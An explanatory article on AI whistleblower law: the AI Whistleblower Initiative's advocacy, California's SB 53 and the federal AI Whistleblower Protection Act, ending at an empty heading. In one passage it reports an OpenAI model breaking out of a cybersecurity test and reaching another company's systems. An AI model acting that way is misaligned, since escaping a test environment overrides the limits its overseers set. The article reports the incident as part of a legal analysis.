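# Karl Koch and the AI Whistleblower Initiative on US AI whistleblower legislation

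## Karl Koch, AIWI and the gap in US whistleblower law

Karl Koch is the founder and managing director of The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports insiders at frontier AI companies, the firms building the most capable models, who want to raise concerns about their employer. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, but most US ones predate the AI industry and fit it badly. AIWI has tried to get lawmakers to fix this, mainly through California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

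In an August 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Koch said he had volunteered as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then left AI safety to work as a management consultant in Hong Kong and start a software company. He returned to the field because of ChatGPT. His first worry was a race between developers. Companies that might agree to go slowly need a way to check each other's statements about speed and safety, and insiders who can speak freely provide one.

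Koch and Maximilian Nebl founded AIWI in early 2024 under the name OAISIS, and Koch says they talked to about 170 governance researchers and some company insiders. AIWI is a project of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a long-standing German support group. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a June 2025 policy paper that Koch co-wrote with Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), still used the old name. A month later, under its new name, AIWI (2025) announced Publish Your Policies, a campaign for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing rules. Only OpenAI had done so at that point.

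Much of AIWI's daily work is supporting insiders directly. Its Third Opinion service lets them ask questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information or naming their employer. AIWI finds independent experts to answer and, if the insider is still concerned, introduces them to lawyers who work for free.

AIWI calls whistleblowers a "backstop" because insiders may be the first, and possibly the only, people to see a catastrophe coming. In *What Happens When Insiders Sound the Alarm on AI?*, a November 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Koch also discussed whistleblowing as a fallback for when other oversight fails. Audits and reporting rules cover risks that somebody has already thought of, whereas an employee can report a problem that no rule covers. His favourite example is internal deployment, when a company uses a model in-house, where outside testers cannot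 watch it. Koch doesn't think whistleblowers are enough on their own. He guesses that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems, and that the truly critical cases may number in the dozens.

### What existing law leaves out

The US has no general federal whistleblower law for employees of private companies. Congress has instead legislated sector by sector. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists separate statutes for railway workers, food workers and people who complain about workplace safety. State laws provide some further protection. The most important here is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California. It forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a violation of any law or regulation to the government or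 inside the company. Where no statute applies, a court may still find that a dismissal violates public policy, but even a lawyer often can't predict whether it will.

Section 1102.5 requires a violation, and much of what worries AI employees may not be one. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives a hypothetical in which safety tests show that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage if a user gets past its safeguards, which takes little effort. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with protections that its own staff consider easy to get around, and it misdescribes the test results in public. An enterprising prosecutor might find a viable charge after a disaster, but until then it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An employee who lost her job for taking the results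 to a government agency might have no claim.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) raise the same doubt about a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

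Some laws do protect warnings about danger itself. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states, but LawAI quotes very similar wording from Illinois's statute, so New York is not the only exception. California's SB 53 has since added some protection for warnings of catastrophic risk.

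Trade secret law makes whistleblowers' position worse. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who hands over test results on a dangerous but lawful model can't count on that immunity.

Lawmakers took up AI whistleblowing after a dispute over OpenAI's contracts with departing employees. In May 2024 news broke that the company was pressing them to sign very broad non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and promise never to criticise it, even on the basis of publicly known facts, or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. In June Kokotajlo and 12 other current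 and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not ...".

Bullock and Arnold trace the AWPA to this controversy. The controversy involved two separate complaints, and a bill could fix only one of them. Kokotajlo's problem was a contract backed by a threat to his savings, and a law that only let people report dangers would have left that threat in place. OpenAI's retreat didn't change the law either, and LawAI points out that another company could still offer its staff the same terms.

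### The parts of a whistleblower statute

AIWI judges bills against *AI Whistleblowing Law* (July 2026), a guide Koch wrote with the policy researcher Abra Ganz. It has seven headings: what people may disclose, whom the law protects, what employers may not do, reporting channels, remedies, notice to employees, and the duties of the agencies that receive reports. Most of the guide is not about AI. Ganz and Koch mark only five recommendations as specific to the industry, and draw much of the rest from general standards, including those of the US Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds and Transparency International. It is easier for a newcomer to think of a whistleblower statute in terms of five questions.

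The material scope of a whistleblower law is what a person may report under it. Ganz and Koch want it to include violations of state and federal law, as well as dangers to public health, public safety or national security, however the danger arises. They would also cover "duty speech", meaning reports that are part of someone's job. Raising problems is part of a safety researcher's job, so without such a clause an employer can argue that the researcher was only doing that job and not whistleblowing.

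Under the reasonable belief test, the law protects a disclosure if a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would have believed it, even if it turns out to be wrong. The whistleblower's motive doesn't matter. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution about a Google employee who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct. As Koch recalls, the employee had happened to use the word "fraud" in internal emails. This helped show that the employee reasonably believed there had been a crime, which made whistleblower protection possible. The case ended in a settlement.

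The test may be harder to meet for AI risks because experts disagree about what is dangerous. About half of the insiders in an AIWI survey had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. This figure is only a rough indication, since Koch did not say how many people responded and AIWI recruited partly through its own network.

**Who is protected?** A basic law covers employees. Ganz and Koch would extend protection to contractors, former staff, job applicants, board members and outside evaluators who test a company's models. They would also cover people who help a whistleblower, and close relatives or co-workers whom the employer might punish instead. A law limited to employees would not have protected Nathan Labenz, an AIWI donor and host of The Cognitive Revolution, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outside evaluator in 2022. He found its safety measures trivially easy to break and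 took his concerns to a board member. OpenAI then removed him from the programme, saying he had discussed the matter with outsiders.

A whistleblower can report inside the company, to the authorities, or to the public. Most start inside. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* cites data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, showing that three-quarters of the people who won its whistleblower awards first tried to settle the matter internally. Ganz and Koch therefore ask for protection for employees who only tell a manager, and for an anonymous internal channel that answers to the board rather than to executives or company lawyers.

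Ganz and Koch would protect reports made outside the company to attorneys general, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. These recipients would need technical expertise and deadlines for replying. No respondent in AIWI's survey felt confident that the government would understand a report or act on it. Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting disclosure to the public. They say such protection would be unprecedented in the US, but note that international best practice includes it when the danger is urgent or grave.

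Retaliation is hard to prove because employers seldom admit to it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the outcome of such a dispute depends heavily on what each side has to prove.

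Ganz and Koch recommend a rule in two steps:

1. The worker shows, by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not), that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. It need not be the only reason or the main one.
2. The employer can still win, but only with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for independent, legitimate reasons.

Suppose an engineer has shown that her warning played some part in her dismissal, and the court thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway for missed deadlines. The company would win if it only had to show that this was more likely than not, but it should lose under the much stricter clear and convincing standard. Ganz and Koch would add a presumption, borrowed from California's SB 497, that any punishment within 90 days of a protected disclosure is retaliation. In effect,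 many workers would no longer have to show that their disclosure played a part in the punishment.

A whistleblower can typically sue or file a complaint with an agency, and may win money or get their old job back. Ganz and Koch want double back pay, legal fees that only the worker can recover, and explicit coverage of lost equity. Because cases are slow (Koch says five, six or seven years), they also want courts to be able to step in early, once there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. Foreign employees face a more urgent problem, because losing their job can mean losing their visa, so the guide proposes giving them temporary permission to stay. It also proposes fines for companies, set as a share of revenue, and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate.

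The guide is somewhat one-sided as a standard for judging legislation because it does not treat trade secrets separately, which OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* lists among the significant trade-offs for legislators. LawAI explains that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's engineer to obtain its secrets, and public disclosure of a dangerous capability might help someone copy it. Ganz and Koch address much of this concern by allowing outside reports only to the authorities.

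### Do whistleblowers catch 40% of fraud?

Ganz and Koch open by claiming that whistleblower protections in other industries "surface 40% of fraud", compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Their footnote cites a law review article, which attributes nearly 40% of initial detections to employee tips and cites a 2017 newspaper story. The numbers match those in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), where tips account for 39.1% of cases and internal audits for 16.5%.

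The figure's meaning changed as it was repeated. ACFE counted tips from anyone, and only 51.5% came from employees. Many of the others came from customers and vendors. Employee tips therefore account for about 20% of cases (51.5% of 40%), or somewhat more if employees also sent some of the anonymous tips. That is still more than the 16.5% for internal audits, but the gap is much smaller than the original comparison of 40% to 16.5% suggests.

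These are also shares of detected fraud only. ACFE's members supplied 2,410 cases investigated in 2014 and 2015, and nobody knows how many frauds went unnoticed. The ranking still seems reliable. Tips came first in every region of the world, and in ACFE's next edition they uncovered 40% of cases, compared with 15% for internal audits.

ACFE did not compare places with strong and weak whistleblower laws, so none of this measures the effect of legal protection. Its closest comparison was between organisations with a reporting hotline, where tips uncovered 47.3% of cases, and those without one, where tips uncovered 28.2%. But a hotline is a company procedure, and large organisations are more likely to have one and differ from small ones in other ways. Tips most often went to supervisors and executives. When the suspect was an executive, 20.4% of tips went to law enforcement or a regulator, and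 ACFE suggests that people may have avoided their supervisors for fear of retaliation.

Generalizing from fraud to AI safety is an even bigger leap. ACFE defines occupational fraud as employees enriching themselves at their employer's expense, so the employer usually has good reason to want the tip. But a researcher who warns that a model is unsafe to release is challenging the employer's own decision.

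The SEC's programme is a closer parallel, since its informants often report on their own companies. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold, though these payments may explain that record as much as legal protection does. *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, a Virginia Law Review article, reports that whistleblowers' careers are routinely ruined where legal protection is weak and that they fare better in the few areas where it is strong.

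That is a decent argument for protecting people who speak up, but it is harder to establish that protection also leads companies to listen. Koch points to a Transparency International study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, whose internal reporting systems improved markedly between 2019 and 2024, after the EU's whistleblowing directive came in. He may well be right that the directive caused the improvement, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from everything else that changed in those five years.

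## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California lawmakers first tried to protect AI whistleblowers in SB 1047, a broad safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Most of the bill dealt with other requirements for the largest models, such as safety protocols, shutdown capabilities and outside audits. Section 22607 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have let employees go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that their company was breaking the bill's safety rules. They could also have reported an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", even if nobody had broken a law.

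"Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. The dangerous model could be any AI model, not only the very large ones that the rest of the bill regulated. Critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His main objections did not concern whistleblowers. Koch's organisation, then called OAISIS, already existed, but its public record on California bills appears to begin with Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

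### The first draft of SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it contained little more than whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an April analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes the early text. The bill applied to companies that had used at least $100 million worth of computing power to train a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Their employees could report a "critical risk", defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, a serious crime by a model acting with little human involvement, or a model's escape from human control.

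The bill's sponsors, including the youth-led group Encode, argued that AI needed special treatment because it was almost unregulated. In older industries, a safety hazard usually breaks some rule, so existing law already protects whoever reports it.

OAISIS responded with the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*. The post is undated, but it discusses the $100 million threshold, which lawmakers had replaced by July 2025. OAISIS supported passing the bill even without changes. It thought Wiener had written the bill to minimize opposition, and it mostly tried to improve the bill within that constraint.

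OAISIS's main complaint was that training cost is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A specialised biology model might be cheap to train, a company could split its work among several smaller models, and falling computing costs would bring more and more capable models below the threshold. OAISIS also objected to the list of harms. A model that mismanaged an electricity grid and caused over $1 billion in damage might not fit any of the four categories. It therefore wanted a catch-all like the one in SB 1047, and lower thresholds, so that employees who were unsure how serious a risk was would not keep quiet.

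OAISIS also wanted penalties to be proportionate to the harm and the Attorney General's office to have technical expertise. It asked for employees to be protected if they went public in urgent cases or after the authorities failed to act, which AIWI's 2026 guide no longer recommends.

### The September 2025 amendments

Wiener expanded the bill considerably over the summer. He added rules on transparency and incident reporting, based on the June 2025 recommendations of a group of experts Newsom had appointed after the veto. The July version also protected outside evaluators. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), firms that assessed catastrophic risks for a developer, and their staff, could take concerns to the developer, the Attorney General or a federal authority.

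Most of this extra protection disappeared within days. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September replaced dozens of lines of the bill. The changes removed protection for contractors and outside evaluators, and left only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" with the new right to report catastrophic risks.

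The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower between the July and September versions. In July the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final text requires a single incident. The July text covered models that helped people carry out cyberattacks, whereas the final text covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. However, the threshold for deaths and serious injuries fell from 100 to 50, which broadened the definition.

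In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same list includes the loss of independent audits and a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker, records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

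It is still unclear who asked for the whistleblower changes. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He defended the compromise, arguing that covering too many people would lead to more unfair use of the law and that companies had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and avoiding needless disputes. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post about an earlier version of the bill, had also called the whistleblower protections "easily abused".

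The trade secret argument is a weak reason to deny protection to most of a company's staff. SB 53 protects reports made to officials or within the company, not to the press or a competitor. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing one. Protecting more employees would have let more people report to the Attorney General without giving more people access to the reports.

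Gandhi's worry about unfair use is more plausible. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report first, and the company would then need strong evidence to defend the dismissal. But any employee in California can already try this by reporting a supposed violation of law, so SB 53 would not have created the problem.

AIWI called the burden of not retaliating, and of telling employees their rights, "extremely low", and estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people would ever be in a position to make a report. This is a good argument against exempting small companies, but it doesn't address the harm that a leak or a weak lawsuit could cause.

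The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to protecting any warnings about danger. They preferred the clear line in existing law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Researchers do often disagree about what is risky, as the groups pointed out, and this will make some cases hard to judge. But a law limited to illegal conduct would leave out the lawful dangers that the bill's sponsors most wanted employees to be able to report.

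### What the enacted law protects

The final law protects any employee who reports a violation, but it protects only some employees who report a danger that involves no violation.

The first kind relies on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the general whistleblower law. SB 53 gave AI companies new duties, and section 1102.5, which the bill did not change, protects employees who report breaches. The duties apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. "Large" frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million a year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

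In early 2026 Koch co-wrote LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, which treats these new grounds for reporting as the law's major success. For example, if a large developer promises in its framework to run a certain test before every release, an engineer who sees it skip the test can report the broken promise to the state without having to show that the model is dangerous.

The second kind of report is new to California's general AI and labour rules, and it is more tightly restricted. Section 1107.1(a)(1), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects a "covered employee" with reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The employee may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate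 the problem.

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include all information security staff, because the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can be a critical safety incident. A court could instead limit it to the team that handles catastrophic risks. Long-term contractors might persuade a court that they are really employees, but an outside evaluator in Nathan Labenz's position in 2022 would probably still have no protection.

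The law also excludes some dangers, however large, including those from lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, gives the example of nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but seriously damaged people's health.

SB 53 protects covered employees who give a warning before any harm occurs, because section 1107.1 covers activities that "pose" a danger and a catastrophic risk is by definition foreseeable. The Public Press misread the law when it reported that SB 53 mostly protects employees only after somebody has been hurt. The newspaper seems to have relied on the definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, but in the whistleblower chapter that definition helps determine who is covered, not what they may report. Harm does matter when an employee reports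 that the company has hidden an incident, because an incident must usually have occurred first. Employees can also report false statements and broken promises in a framework when no harm has occurred.

### An employee who foresees $500 million in damage

Suppose a safety engineer, clearly a covered employee, concludes that her company's model could carry out a cyberattack on its own and cause $500 million in damage, but no deaths or serious injuries. The company has broken no law. SB 1047 would probably have protected her, since $500 million in damage was enough under that bill. SB 53 requires more than $1 billion, so it wouldn't protect her whether she warned the Attorney General or only told her manager.

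She is protected, however, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the damage could exceed $1 billion, even if an investigation later puts it at $500 million.

A harder case falls in between, where her best estimate is $500 million but there is a real chance of much worse damage. The definition refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of damage above $1 billion, not to the most likely outcome, so she would have a decent argument. But she would be risking her job on a court agreeing. OAISIS raised almost exactly this problem in its response to the first draft, and lawmakers did not resolve it.

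She might do better to look for a violation, such as a misleading public statement about the model's risks. She could also sue for dismissal in violation of public policy, a claim Luskin notes does not depend on SB 53's thresholds. Under New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law signed in December 2025, whistleblowers rely on the state's existing protection for warnings of danger, which has no such minimum.

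### Internal channels and penalties

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

LawAI approves of the reports to directors but doubts that anonymity will hold, because the channel may be open to only a few people and the law does not forbid a company from identifying them. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore follow the procedure, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

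Employees who have a claim get fairly strong procedural rights. The law uses the burden of proof that AIWI recommends. A court must grant appropriate temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules, and an appeal does not suspend that relief. Luskin criticises the law for not specifying back pay or damages, though LawAI expects that successful whistleblowers will be able to recover damages.

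The Labor Commissioner can fine a company only up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the minimum revenue of a large frontier developer. SB 53's $1 million penalty covers failures such as not reporting an incident, but not retaliation. SB 1047 would have used the same Labor Code fine, but it would also have let the Attorney General seek punitive damages.

SB 53 does more about the contracts that started the OpenAI controversy. Gantt, writing for OnLabor, points out that the ban covers contracts as well as company policies, so a frontier developer can't use an NDA to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. It also can't use a contract to stop such an employee from reporting violations under section 1102.5. But the law doesn't address companies taking back equity, as the Public Press notes, and it might not bar a contract that only forbids public criticism.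 The law would therefore have solved only part of Daniel Kokotajlo's problem.

### What became of OAISIS's requests

| OAISIS's request | Enacted law |
|---|---|
| No compute threshold | 10^26 operations instead of $100 million in computing costs |
| Coverage of specialised models | Foundation models only |
| A catch-all category of risk | No catch-all |
| Lower harm thresholds | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100; the $1 billion threshold is unchanged |
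| Protection for going public | None |
| Explicit protection for good-faith reports of risks that prove smaller | None; the employee needs reasonable cause |
| Penalties in proportion to the harm | Fines of up to $10,000 for retaliation |
| Technical capacity at the Attorney General's office | No provision |
| Minimum standards for internal channels | Anonymity, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, all in the first draft |
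| A duty to tell regulators about risks raised internally | No such duty, but companies must report incidents, and large ones must summarise their assessments of risks from internal use |
| An advice service for potential whistleblowers | None |

Only the threshold for deaths and injuries clearly moved toward OAISIS's position. There is no evidence that OAISIS caused this change, and neither the April nor the September committee analysis lists OAISIS as a registered supporter.

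Its objection to the compute threshold now looks stronger than it did in 2025. According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. Anthropic was not among them, although its letter of support, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said the bill governed "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". Other companies may have passed the threshold without disclosing it.

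The threshold determines which companies the law covers. A company with even one model above it is a frontier developer, and its covered employees can report catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models, including those below the threshold.

Ordinary employees lose more because they can only report violations, and SB 53's rules on frameworks and transparency reports apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a company's model is smaller, its employees have fewer possible violations to report. A new company that reached the frontier of AI capability without ever crossing that threshold would be exempt from SB 53 altogether. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them.

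### What happens to a report

A protected report is only useful if somebody can act on it. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company is doing something dangerous but legal, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. LawAI also criticises the lack of confidentiality rules for reports to the authorities. This criticism is a little too harsh, because covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing hotline, and the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

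Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, welcomed the law but argued that it puts too much of the burden on employees. A company need not tell the state the specifics of a risk from a released model until harm has occurred, so an employee may have to risk her career to report them. They hoped that the Office of Emergency Services would use its powers to demand detailed risk assessments from companies. This seems optimistic, since the law requires only summaries of assessments of internal use and gives the office no express power to dictate what the assessments contain. They also hoped that SB 53 would force California to build expertise in AI. The Attorney General's office had already announced that it was hiring an AI expert, which partly meets OAISIS's request, though the law does not require it.

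There are no public figures on how often employees have used the new protections since they took effect in January 2026. The Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports every year, starting in 2027.

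## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the changes AIWI wants

The AWPA would give AI workers anywhere in the US a federal right to report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. Grassley introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill is short and, unlike SB 53, sets no minimum for computing power, company revenue or expected deaths.

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report:

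- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

To be protected, workers would need only a reasonable belief that there is a problem. They could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with it. The bill does not protect reports to the press.

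A worker who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department, under procedures that Congress wrote for aviation whistleblowers. These include the two-step burden of proof that AIWI recommends. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The option to sue matters because the department can be very slow. According to Wilson and colleagues, the department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett.

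A worker who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

AIWI wants Congress to pass the bill. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a July 2026 paper by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, compares the bill with AIWI's guide to best practice. Koch and Ganz are among the paper's four authors, and AIWI produced it with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. The paper finds that the bill "already meets most of what strong AI whistleblower legislation requires" and proposes 12 amendments.

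Their comparison lists the bill's deadline as at least six years, which overstates the time workers have. The six years apply to lawsuits, and a worker must first complain to the Labor Department before suing. Wilson and colleagues note that workers have only 90 days to complain under the aviation law. The AWPA borrows that law's procedures, so a worker who waited four months could lose her claim. None of the 12 amendments deals with the 90-day deadline.

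### Must the company have failed to respond?

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for three decades. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. The engineer who foresees $500 million in damage would therefore not have to argue about SB 53's $1 billion threshold. LawAI gives another example that the first draft of SB 53 would probably not have covered, a model that gives terrorists very effective help with conventional explosives.

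Bullock and Arnold expect that the standard would not cover fears of highly speculative future harms. An engineer with worrying test results would have a much better claim than a colleague who believes the company's whole research programme will end badly.

Gitau and colleagues first propose deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that the bill protects reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees does. They say that no other federal whistleblower law contains this requirement and that courts would need years to work out what it means. Meanwhile, a whistleblower would have to show both the danger and the inadequate response, and an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

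This somewhat overstates the problem. The bill protects reports of conduct that a worker "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. She would need only reasonable grounds for thinking so, and a token response would not remove them.

The timing of a report is a bigger difficulty. Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday that a model can help design a pathogen, and she tells her manager on Tuesday. The company has not failed to respond, because it has not yet had a chance to. If it fires her on Wednesday, it could argue that she never reported a violation. The current wording might therefore give the least protection to early warnings, which are often the most useful.

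The wording is defensible, though. Developers test models partly to find dangerous capabilities, so finding one isn't misconduct, and the company should be judged on how it responds. The sponsors may well have had this in mind, since *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, describes the bill as covering "failures to respond to substantial dangers". Bullock and Arnold mention the requirement without objecting to it, and they consider the protection for reports of danger the most important part of the bill.

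On balance, deleting the words seems right. Protecting a report does not penalise a company for having a dangerous model, and a company that has handled the danger well has little to fear from a confidential report to a regulator. The bill also has no such requirement for security lapses, so as drafted it gives an engineer who reports that thieves could steal a model an easier claim than one who reports that the model is dangerous. If the sponsors want companies to have a chance to respond first, they could keep the requirement for reports to the government and drop it for internal ones.

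### Breaches of state AI law

The bill covers only violations of federal law, but states have passed most of the recent rules on AI. Gitau and colleagues cite laws in California, New York and Colorado, and would add violations of any state law to the extent that it concerns AI. They would also let whistleblowers report to state regulators and attorneys general, although the bill's reference to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" may already include them.

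Gitau and colleagues again cite the Whistleblower Protection Act as precedent, because it covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation". That act governs how the federal government treats its own staff, so it is a weaker precedent for a law on private companies. They accept that their proposal would add legal complications.

Contractors and people in states with weaker laws would benefit most from this. Employees in California would gain less, because section 1102.5 already protects them when they report a breach of state law. They would still become eligible for double back pay.

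The amendment would also partly address another criticism of the bill. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, argues that the bill should protect people who report that a company has ignored its own safety procedures, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni as an example. Wilson and colleagues similarly wanted to protect reports of broken public commitments. SB 53 forbids large developers from breaking their published safety frameworks, so if the AWPA covered state law, it would at least protect people who report those violations.

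### An outside evaluator who sees misreported results

AI companies often let independent organisations test their models before release, sometimes without paying them. These testers may see a company report its results selectively or mislead a regulator. The AWPA defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, so many testers have no protection against the company whose model they test.

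Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would define "employer" to include any entity that can influence the person's work through a written contract, whether or not it pays them. Evaluation organisations could themselves qualify for protection.

For example, suppose a researcher works for a non-profit that tests a lab's unreleased model under an unpaid partnership. She sees the lab leave its worst results out of a public safety report and tells a federal agency. The lab cuts off her access to the model and asks the non-profit to take her off the project.

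Under the bill as written, she has no claim against the lab because she is not its employee or contractor and it doesn't pay her. If the non-profit fired her to please the lab, she might have a claim against the non-profit, since the bill doesn't require the violation to be the employer's own. A volunteer without an employer would have nobody to sue.

She would also need a reasonable belief that the lab had broken federal law or failed to respond to a substantial danger. A misleading safety report might break only SB 53.

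With AIWI's amendments, her written agreement would bring her under the law, and the lab would count as an employer. Reporting a breach of SB 53 would be enough to qualify for protection, and she could go straight to federal court. But winning might not bring her much. She is unpaid, so double back pay would be worth nothing, and she would depend on damages or on an order restoring her access. The drafting also needs more work. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of employment or contract work, and the lab could argue that access to a model isn't covered by either. Gitau and colleagues don't propose adding loss of access to the list of forbidden punishments.

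Congress has extended whistleblower laws beyond direct employees before. In 2013 it protected the employees of federal contractors. It had also widened the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, to cover employees of subsidiaries. By then the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

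These precedents support the general idea better than the specific proposal. In *Lawson*, the workers sued their own employer, whereas the researcher in the example needs protection from a company that doesn't employ her.

Sayidali and colleagues name unpaid testers as one of three significant gaps in the federal proposals, along with restrictive agreements and equity. They also worry that independent researchers who probe AI systems without an invitation may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. AIWI's amendment would do little for those researchers, since it covers only people with a written agreement and access to something non-public.

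### Agreements that discourage reports

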